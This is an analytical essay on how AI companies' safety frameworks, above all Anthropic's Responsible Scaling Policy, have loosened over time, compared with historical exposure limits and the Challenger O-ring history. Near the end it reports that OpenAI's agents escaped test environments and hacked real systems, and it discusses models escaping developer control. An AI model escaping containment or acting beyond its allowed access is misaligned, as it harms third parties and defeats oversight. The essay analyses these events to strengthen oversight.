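Under version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force before 2026, Anthropic could deploy or even store a model only if the model was far enough below the capability thresholds or the required safeguards were in place.

Version 3.0 replaced this with a list of what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors and a list of what the whole industry should do to keep the risk low. Anthropic says of the industry-wide measures that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that the total risk from all developers is what matters to society. If a careful company stops while others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

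The promise to delay now depends on competitors. It applies in two cases:

- Anthropic has built, or is about to build, a model that crosses the AI research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. It must then delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for its safety. It must then match their precautions, and delay until it does.

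Both cases require evidence about rivals' unreleased models or private safeguards, which rivals have good reason to keep secret. In the second case, one careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from the promise.

*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, sets out what Anthropic still promises on its own. The promises are firmest at the thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, dangers the company already knows how to handle. There it must keep at least its existing safeguards, such as filters and security controls. At the sabotage threshold, it must describe its models' abilities and how it monitors them. The promises are softest at the AI research threshold, which covers the danger Anthropic understands least. There it must pursue the goals in a public "roadmap", which it calls "ambitious, yet achievable" but says "are not hard commitments".

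The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions. In the company's defence, earlier versions of the policy had warned that it might lower its requirements if competitors didn't adopt similar ones. But people could reasonably read that as an emergency exception, and it is now part of the policy's basic design.

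This change is erosion under the definition used for chemicals and radiation, because it was prompted by competition and not by evidence that the models were safer than previously thought. Anthropic may still be right that stopping alone would do more harm than good. Japan also had no new evidence about radiation when it raised the limit for emergency workers to 250 mSv, and that decision was defensible. But Japan restored the old limit within nine months, while Anthropic has set no date or condition for restoring the promise.

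Under the new policy, Anthropic must now also publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering the threats, the safeguards and the company's reasons for going ahead. If a report on a model that crosses the AI research threshold leaves out important information, an outside reviewer must examine the fuller version. In April, version 3.2 allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps oversee the company, to request a review at any time.

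### A factor of 1.97

Outsiders could check these reports. In May 2026, METR (2026), the research group that had compared the twelve frameworks, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its February argument about the risks of automated research.

In August, Anthropic estimated in the public version of its *Risk Report* (2026) that AI was speeding up its progress by less than a factor of 2. METR read the private version and responded in November with its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July.

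The disagreement was partly about rounding. By METR's reckoning, one leading indicator in the private report pointed to progress 1.97 times as fast as before. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". In the private version, Anthropic said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2, though it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed at that point.

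No measurement of AI progress is precise enough to distinguish a 1.97-fold speedup from a twofold one. In a wider study that ran until late October, METR found that Anthropic's models' combined scores on many tests had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about how hard the tests were, the estimate could be from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of the METR team concluded that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as it had been, but would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

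When estimates are this uncertain, it matters whether a company acts on its best estimate or leaves a margin. The hypothetical committee that set chemical limits acted when there was a 5% chance of harm. A company applying the same rule here would have acted well before its best estimate reached 2. Anthropic's threshold has no such margin, and in 2024 Anthropic removed the sixfold buffer that might have provided one.

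AI also has to be a plausible cause of the acceleration. METR subjectively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase by October 2026, and thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves. In informal polls, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

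METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't check it. Anthropic said it was removing details that could help other developers go faster. Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the redacted evidence, concluded from the published assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

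### The determination of November 2026

Anthropic announced its decision in documents for its stock market listing. In its first filing, on 26 October, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already occurred, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said it had determined that the threshold was met, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages.

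The day before the determination, Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.2 and said it did not think this model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. That statement is compatible with the determination because the policy counts a doubling of progress that Anthropic either observes or expects. Including expectations strengthens the definition, since the research behind a doubling is months old by the time test scores show it. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen, and METR lists Anthropic's forecasts for future models among the material it could not share.

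The policy attaches several plans to the threshold, none of which requires Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic is to carry out ambitious research on security, keep comprehensive records of its AI development, test its models' behaviour systematically, and get better at breaking its own safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company had already completed the last of these on 6 October, almost three months early, and took it off the roadmap on 19 October.

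The stricter duties, including outside review and the conditional promise to delay, apply to "highly capable" models, which the policy defines as those that cross the threshold. The determination is based on models Anthropic expects to build, so it isn't clear which of these duties apply yet. Anthropic said on 10 November that it was still evaluating the implications.

On 30 November, Anthropic delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. It will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), presents these measures as voluntary first steps towards legislation he wants. He still considers a halt to AI development "both infeasible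 and undesirable".

Anthropic therefore delayed for six weeks on its own, nine months after it had stopped promising to act alone. This weakens the argument that a company in a race cannot accept any unilateral delay, although six weeks is a much smaller setback than an open-ended stop. A voluntary delay also protects people only while the company's leaders choose to continue it. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which was still current when the company updated its policy page on 2 December, does not require the same delay next time.

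### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

OpenAI added a competitor clause to its framework in April 2025, almost a year before Anthropic's rewrite. The clause allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. These conditions narrow the clause, but Stelling and colleagues warn that companies which measure risk against their competitors could weaken their standards together.

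The same revision weakened OpenAI's promise to "continue to enable external research and government access" to its models. Zhu found that only an optional clause about outside evaluation remained, and that none of the twelve items in OpenAI's changelog mentioned the change.

Google DeepMind's threshold for AI research once included a number. A model would cross it if AI progress was "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The later wording is "substantially accelerating from historical rates". This made the threshold vaguer in two ways, although DeepMind's announcement described its capability levels as "sharpened". The new wording doesn't specify how much acceleration is enough, and "historical rates" could include recent years in which AI was already speeding up research. If it does, the threshold gets harder to cross every year. Anthropic avoids this problem by comparing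 its progress with periods in which AI contributed little.

Google's documentation for its Gemini 4 Argon model lists both of the company's AI research thresholds as not reached, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. Google and Anthropic no longer measure against the same standard, so this doesn't necessarily mean Google is behind Anthropic.

Meta used to say that it would not release a model that reached its "high" risk level. It now says that it can deploy such a model with mitigations. The practical difference may be small, because the older policy also called for Meta to reduce the model's risk to "moderate", after which Meta could release it. The size of the difference depends on how much risk Meta accepts once the mitigations are in place. Meta's revision also added 57 commitments, far more than any other revision.

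xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, dropped a numerical criterion from its framework. Numbers are among the few commitments that outsiders can catch a company breaking, so removing one makes the framework harder to enforce even if the company's behaviour stays the same. xAI has also never published an account of what it changed in any of its four revisions.

### Level, precision, consequence and timing

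The table sorts the main changes by what the company changed. "Level" is how capable a model must be to cross a threshold, "precision" is how exactly the company defines or tests the threshold, and "consequence" is what the company must do once a model crosses it.

| Change | Kind | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0: AI research threshold added | Level | Tighter |
| Anthropic 2.0: autonomy threshold becomes a checkpoint | Consequence | Looser |
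| Anthropic 2.0: sixfold buffer dropped | Precision | Looser |
| Anthropic 2.0: full tests every six months instead of three | Timing | Looser |
| Anthropic 2.1: threshold added for helping state weapons programmes | Level | Tighter |
| Anthropic 2.1: AI research threshold split in two | Precision | Tighter |
| Anthropic 2.2: more insiders excluded from the security standard | Consequence | Looser |
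| Anthropic 3.0: entry-level research threshold dropped | Level | Looser |
| Anthropic 3.0: promise to stop made conditional | Consequence | Looser |
| Anthropic 3.0: Risk Report every three to six months | Timing | Tighter |
| Anthropic 3.1: "double" refers to capabilities | Level | Looser |
| Anthropic 3.2: Trust can request outside review | Consequence | Tighter |
| Anthropic 3.3: threshold for new biological and chemical weapons revised | Level | Unclear |
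| Anthropic 3.4: steady pace no longer counts | Level | Looser |
| Anthropic 3.4: reports may omit the last 30 days | Timing | Looser |
| OpenAI 2: competitor clause | Consequence | Looser |
| DeepMind: "2x" deleted | Precision | Looser |
| Meta 2: "do not release" becomes "deploy with mitigations" | Consequence | Looser |
| xAI: numerical criterion dropped | Precision | Looser |

Thirteen of these 19 changes loosened a framework, five tightened one, and one is unclear. The list is a selection, so this proportion is weaker evidence than Zhu's. Companies tightened their frameworks mainly by adding thresholds and reports. They loosened them most often, in five of the 13 cases, by changing what they have to do when a model crosses a threshold.

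Anthropic loosened one of its security requirements shortly before it first had to meet it. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 14 May 2025, excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that its next level of security, ASL-3, had to withstand. Eight days later, the company put ASL-3 into effect for the first time. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that misuse was more likely to come from users who got around the filters, and it may well be right.

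### When an unchanged number loses force

A threshold can also weaken while its number stays the same. Lawmakers wanted a simple way to identify the most advanced models, and many chose the amount of computation used to train them. In October 2023, a US executive order, since revoked, required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, uses the same figure to define a frontier model.

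Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. He added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. A rule covering only models above that threshold would therefore have missed some of the world's most capable models, and outsiders relying on those estimates might not have noticed.

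The line lost its force because algorithms improved. In the policy's example of normal progress, Anthropic assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient every year. At that rate, training that needed 10²⁶ operations in 2023 would need only a twenty-seventh as many three years later:

10²⁶ ÷ 3³ ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁴

Lawmakers would have had to lower the threshold by a factor of 27 to keep covering models of the same ability. Leaving it unchanged had the same effect as raising it 27-fold, so this counts as erosion, like the unchanged drinking-water limit in the first example.

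Compute still has advantages as a trigger. A company can calculate it before training begins, but it has to build and test a model to learn what it can do. Kaplan himself calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Some legal duties also apply to any company that has trained at least one model above the threshold, so a developer remains covered even if most of its models fall below it. Duties that apply to each model separately are more likely to miss new models because those models may fall below the threshold.

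## What does the record predict for AI capability thresholds?

AI capability thresholds resemble the older limits that eroded or stood still more than the ones that tightened. The companies that must obey them also write them, and no law holds their rivals to the same standard. They will therefore most likely erode further through 2028, mainly in what companies promise to do once a model crosses a threshold. A serious accident or a law that sets one standard for every developer could reverse this.

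### How AI thresholds compare with exposure limits

| Feature | Older limits that tightened | AI capability thresholds | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the limit | Usually a regulator or expert committee | The company that must follow it | Erosion |
| Who pays for strictness | Employers, factories, water suppliers | The same company, through delays and lost sales | Erosion |
| Whether people can count the harm | Yes, though often decades late | Partly for hacking, not for a catastrophe that hasn't happened | Delay |
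| Whether compliance gets cheaper | Often, once firms had to comply | Yes for some safeguards, no for stopping | Tighter safeguards |
| Whether rivals are bound | Yes, where the limit was law | Only by their own frameworks | Erosion |
| How fast the hazard grows | Slowly or not at all | Noticeably within months | Early pressure to rewrite |

When OSHA cut the vinyl chloride limit to 1 ppm, every American PVC maker had to comply, so none of them lost customers to a less careful American rival. An AI company that holds back a model on its own could lose customers to a less careful rival.

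Filters that stop a model from helping with biological weapons can become cheaper and more accurate, as water treatment did. But a pause gets more expensive as models improve, because the company gives up more revenue for each month it waits. This may be one reason Anthropic's promises remain strongest for chemical and biological weapons, where it already has safeguards, and are weakest for AI research.

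Outsiders also have little to measure. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, compared five companies' 2025 frameworks with the EU's code of practice for AI and found that most thresholds were described in words. xAI was an exception, requiring its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and to be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. But xAI did not connect either number to a particular threat or safeguard. An exposure limit of 10 ppm is useful because someone has worked out what happens to people at 10 ppm, but nobody had worked out what harm to expect at these scores.

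### When the operator writes the limit

The closest older comparisons to AI capability thresholds are limits that organisations set for themselves, and not all of these were lax. The Manhattan Project cut its own plutonium limit to a fifth within about a year, even though this meant taking workers off plutonium work sooner. After the Fukushima accident, local fishing cooperatives resumed selling a species only when samples were well below the government's limit.

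The Manhattan Project and the cooperatives both had reasons to be strict that AI companies mostly lack. The Manhattan Project had direct evidence from animals, and no competitor was selling the same product. The cooperatives needed shoppers to trust their fish, and anyone with a detector could test it. A customer who buys access to an AI model can't easily check whether it would help a stranger build a weapon, and gains little personally if it refuses.

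Workplace limits are a less favorable comparison, because company employees drafted the case for limits on their employers' products, and many of those limits ended up close to what industry was already achieving. The space shuttle is better documented because investigators later opened NASA's records.

### How NASA came to accept damaged O-rings

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between segments of the shuttle's solid-fuel boosters. Under the original design, hot gas was never supposed to reach the rings. After the second flight, in November 1981, engineers found that gas had eaten into one. They tested deliberately damaged rings, found that a ring could lose more material than this and still seal, and classed the erosion as an acceptable risk. They reasoned similarly when they found damage after later flights. On 28 January 1986, after an unusually cold night, a joint failed and Challenger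 broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the "normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She used NASA's documents and investigators' interviews to argue that engineers and managers had mostly followed the safety rules, contrary to a common explanation that managers had knowingly broken them to keep to the schedule. Each decision to fly became part of the case for the next one, so nobody had to decide all at once that a leaking joint was acceptable.

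The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, rejected officials' claim of "a safety factor of three." They had based it on the erosion going only a third as deep as the cut that made a ring fail in a test. Feynman argued that the rings were not supposed to erode at all, so any erosion meant that the engineers did not understand the joint. Toxicologists apply a safety factor to a dose that caused no detectable harm, whereas NASA applied one to damage that had already begun.

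The evidence was also selective. On the night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the boosters' manufacturer, recommended waiting for warmer weather. The discussion focused on flights with damaged rings, which had taken place on both warm and cool days, so temperature seemed to make little difference. When the commission later included the undamaged flights, it found that joints had been damaged on all four flights at 63 °F (17 °C) or colder, but on only three of the 20 warmer ones.

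Vaughan's critics think she attributes too much to culture. Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied accidents in complex systems, argued that power was the decisive factor. In July 1985, the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly had warned his managers in writing of a possible "catastrophe of the highest order", and the night before Challenger's launch they overruled their engineers after NASA objected to a delay. Vaughan's account seems stronger for the four years of gradual acceptance, and Perrow's for the final decision. We also can't tell from this case how often such drift ends in disaster, because NASA accepted many other faults that never destroyed a shuttle. NASA did repeat the pattern, though, growing used to foam breaking off the fuel tank before a piece fatally damaged Columbia in 2003.

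AI companies could drift in either way. Zhu tests another of Vaughan's ideas, "structural secrecy", in which specialists each see their own part of a process and nobody sees all the changes together. This could explain why companies' changelogs omit so many edits, but not why they omit weakened commitments more often than strengthened ones. For that, Zhu prefers a theory that organisations show outsiders a formal structure that differs from what they do.

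The remedy depends on which explanation is right. A marked-up copy of every change helps people who haven't noticed the drift, but it does little for an engineer who has noticed it and been overruled by her managers.

### Clauses tied to competitors

Several frameworks let a company lower its safeguards because a rival has weaker ones. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, October 2025) found thirteen organisations with a framework, at least six of which considered competitors' models when judging risk, explicitly or by implication. Anthropic's first policy allowed lower safeguards for this reason only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting governments. Google DeepMind added a broad clause of this kind in February 2025 and removed it that September, but kept a narrower one on security.

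The argument for these clauses is that if a dangerous model is already available, one careful company can't make the world much safer by restricting its own. To rely on this argument, a company has to establish that the rival's model is as capable as its own, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that matching those safeguards would not add much risk. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can do this, since companies struggle to assess even their own models.

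OpenAI promises to stay more protective than the rival, but that promise may still allow much weaker safeguards. Suppose its filters stop 99% of attempts to get help with a weapon, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose filters stop 80%. OpenAI could lower its own figure to 85% and still be more protective, although 15 attempts in 100 would now succeed instead of 1. Its framework also forbids any change that would meaningfully increase the overall risk. The lower figure would meet that condition only if attackers know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both.

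The argument is even weaker for a model that might escape its developer's control. If one such model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, two independent ones together have about a 2% chance.

Small concessions can also add up. If ten decisions in a row each raise total risk by 5%, an increase each company might reasonably call small, the final risk is about 1.63 times the original (1.05¹⁰). If every company compares itself with the current state of the industry instead of a fixed starting point, none will record an increase of more than 5%.

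No limit in the older record worked this way. Williams and colleagues point out that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers. European transport regulation does compare systems, but it requires a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art.

Courts might not accept the argument either. Williams and colleagues describe a worker employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause cancer. Each mine's operator could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, yet some courts would hold all five liable. An AI company that recognised a risk and then dropped its safeguards would also struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

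### Four forecasts for the end of 2028

More than one of these forecasts could come true, since a company might tighten its security while weakening its promise to stop.

| Forecast | What has to be true | What would count against it by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Tightening after an incident, or as safeguards get cheaper | People can trace the harm to a model, and a practical remedy exists | Despite the 2026 hacks, OpenAI's framework contains no new binding rules on isolating and monitoring models during tests |
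| Erosion under competition | Restraint costs a company business, and no law binds its rivals | In a count like Zhu's for 2027 and 2028, fewer than half of the changes to existing commitments weaken them |
| Justified loosening as tests improve | The limit includes a margin, and better tests show that it is larger than necessary | No company has relaxed a safeguard on the basis of test results that outside reviewers accepted |
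| Case-by-case arguments replace thresholds | Tests can't rule out dangerous abilities, and regulators accept a written argument instead | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all still tie specific safeguards to stated levels of ability |

Erosion is the most likely of the four because its premises already hold. Counting weakened commitments would not be enough to confirm it, since some changes might rest on new evidence of safety. The count would also be misleading if companies made many small improvements and one large concession.

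Limits tighten only when people can see the harm and trace its cause. Vinyl chloride caused a rare cancer in workers at identifiable factories, and OSHA acted within a year. AI may have had a smaller incident of this kind in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from test environments and hacked real systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the state sued in November. California alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also accuses the company of withholding details from investigators.

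These allegations concern how OpenAI contained and monitored its models, not how capable a model must be to cross a threshold. An incident like this is therefore more likely to lead to stricter testing rules than to lower thresholds. Frameworks could also tighten without an incident if safeguards become cheaper and companies begin to apply them to less capable models.

The ideal committee would usually loosen its limits justifiably, but it needs a margin to give back. Anthropic created one in May 2025, when it applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 before it had determined whether the model needed them. This margin resembles the extra safety factor in a temporary ADI. Stevia did not change while JECFA waited for a study, but an AI company may replace a model with a more capable one that needs the safeguards before it can show that the original didn't.

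Anthropic has already partly adopted case-by-case argument in its Risk Reports. The most successful older counterpart is the radiation protection rule ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable"), which also relied on operators' explanations, but only below a fixed dose limit that no explanation could override. NASA also wrote a rationale for each decision to fly the Space Shuttle with known O-ring erosion, and its reviewers could always find an acceptable one. If companies replace thresholds entirely with case-by-case argument, the result will probably depend on whether an outsider has the power to reject the argument.

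### Can new laws change the direction?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, made these documents partly binding. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large developer to publish a framework, comply with it and review it every year. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. New York's RAISE Act will impose the same duties from 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026).

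The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies can use it to comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* asks signatories to attach a changelog to each update of their framework, describing how and why it has changed. According to Zhu, they must also send the update to the EU's AI Office within five business days.

None of these laws specifies where a company must set its thresholds or forbids it to weaken them. A company that has promised to pause can't ignore the promise, but it can delete it and explain why. The fact that competitors made no such promise would be a justification, and the California statute sets no standard for how good a justification must be.

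The penalties might even encourage vagueness. In New York, a company that breaks its own framework could pay up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. It can reduce that risk by making vaguer promises or fewer of them. The incentive is probably weak, however. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million face these penalties, so the largest first penalty is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

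Zhu compared three revisions completed before SB 53 took effect with five completed afterwards. The company's own account did not clearly identify 60% of the changes in the earlier revisions and 67% in the later ones. Eight revisions are too few to rule out an effect, but there is no sign yet that the law helped.

The older record suggests which remedies might do more:

| Mechanism | Closest older counterpart | What happened there |
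|---|---|---|
| Duty to follow a published standard | US law that adopted the 1968 workplace list | The limits became enforceable, then froze |
| Duty to give reasons | ACGIH's published reasons for its limits | Critics could find weak evidence, but many limits stayed in place |
| Scheduled review | Temporary ADIs, European import limits | Worked best when a missed deadline had consequences |
| Outside scientific review | National Academy panel on arsenic in water | Supported the stricter limit, which the government kept |
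| Ban on weakening | US law on drinking water | Has so far prevented higher limits, but not attempts to delay or withdraw them |
| One limit for all rivals | US vinyl chloride limit | The industry complied and resumed growing |
| Competitor clause | None | – |

#### Redlines and outside review

Redlines have no close counterpart among the older limits, but legislatures have long used them. The New York bill that amended the RAISE Act underlines new wording and brackets deleted wording, but doesn't require AI companies to do the same. When Anthropic revised its policy from version 3.0 to 3.1, its redline showed all five material changes, while its written summaries didn't clearly identify two of them.

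Anthropic did not publish a redline for its largest revision, from version 2.2 to 3.0. Zhu found that Anthropic's account of that revision left out the removal of a promise to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards. Zhu therefore proposes that the law require companies to list every material change and its direction. Readers could then spot erosion sooner, but they still could not stop it.

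External review can put more pressure on a company, but its effect depends on what the reviewer examines. In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to pass a law requiring annual independent audits of AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits begin in 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Auditors will check whether companies comply with their own standards (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026), so a company with an undemanding framework could pass easily. By contrast, the academy's panel on arsenic examined whether the limit itself was safe, as did METR when it questioned whether Anthropic's models had already crossed the research threshold.

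#### Concessions before the laws took effect

The state laws became weaker on their way through the legislatures. To meet opponents' concerns, California legislators dropped SB 53's independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and raised the revenue at which a company counts as large from $100 million to $500 million, according to the California Assembly. In New York, the amendment cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

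Another change to SB 53 could matter more in the long run. An earlier version would have let California's attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the final text, instead requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and send recommendations to the legislature. The first review, due by 1 January 2027, includes the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which some of the most capable models already fall below. If legislators ignore the recommendations, the threshold will stay the same, as most of OSHA's limits have.

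The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations has the opposite problem. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter wrote it for about 5 to 15 companies, but they warned that the threshold could soon cover hundreds of models. They want the Commission to update the threshold and regularly review the chapter, for example every two years.

These difficulties support the case for starting with disclosure. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency suits a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow, and OSHA's frozen list shows how such rules can go out of date. But disclosure does not solve the competitive problem. The vinyl chloride limit solved it by binding every American producer at once, and no current AI law does that.

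Enforcement could still make the disclosure laws stronger than they look. New York's attorney general announced an AI unit in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The state's new AI office may also require more reporting without going back to the legislature. The EU Code calls on companies to set measurable thresholds with safety margins, the closest these rules come to a safety factor.

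### Objections to the comparison

Exposure limits rest on some relation between dose and harm, but nobody can draw a curve showing how much more likely a catastrophe becomes as an AI model gets better at biology or AI research. The benchmark's numbers, such as the 83% of revisions that should loosen a cautious limit, therefore don't carry over to AI. The missing curve matters less for predicting how institutions behave. The committees that set the first radiation limits and many early workplace limits had no reliable curve either, and cost and procedure still influenced what they did. Lacking a curve may even make erosion easier, since a company can describe almost any change to a threshold as reflecting a better understanding of the risk.

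The difference in speed is a harder objection to answer. Benzene's limit fell over 78 years, while Anthropic has revised its policy eight times in less than three years. Many older limits tightened only because researchers had decades to count illnesses, and AI companies won't have that long.

Rapid AI progress also uses up safety margins. In Anthropic's policy example, effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year. At that pace, the sixfold buffer that Anthropic dropped in 2024 would have lasted about ten months (ln 6 ÷ ln 9 ≈ 0.8 years). Even toxicology's factor of 100 would have lasted only about two years. So the older record probably overstates how much evidence can tighten AI thresholds and how much protection a fixed margin provides.

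There are also few independent cases. The same committees set many of the older limits, often using the same methods. Zhu traced twelve AI revisions in detail, but four were by xAI, and companies copy one another's frameworks. The record includes only a handful of limits that operators wrote for themselves, and their outcomes were mixed. This is a good reason to treat the forecasts as rough judgements and to state in advance what would count against them.

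The most serious objection is that AI might cause harm that nobody can undo. Limits for vinyl chloride, lead and radiation tightened after people had died or fallen ill, but society survived and could learn from those harms. If a catastrophe is the first clear evidence that an AI threshold was too loose, tightening it afterward may be useless.

The comparison still applies to smaller failures, which may come first. NASA saw joint damage on seven flights before Challenger and treated it as evidence that the rings could tolerate damage. AI companies could make the same mistake with a model that escapes a test environment and does little harm. They would be more likely to learn from the escape if their frameworks required them to treat any escape as a failure of the safeguards, however minor the consequences.
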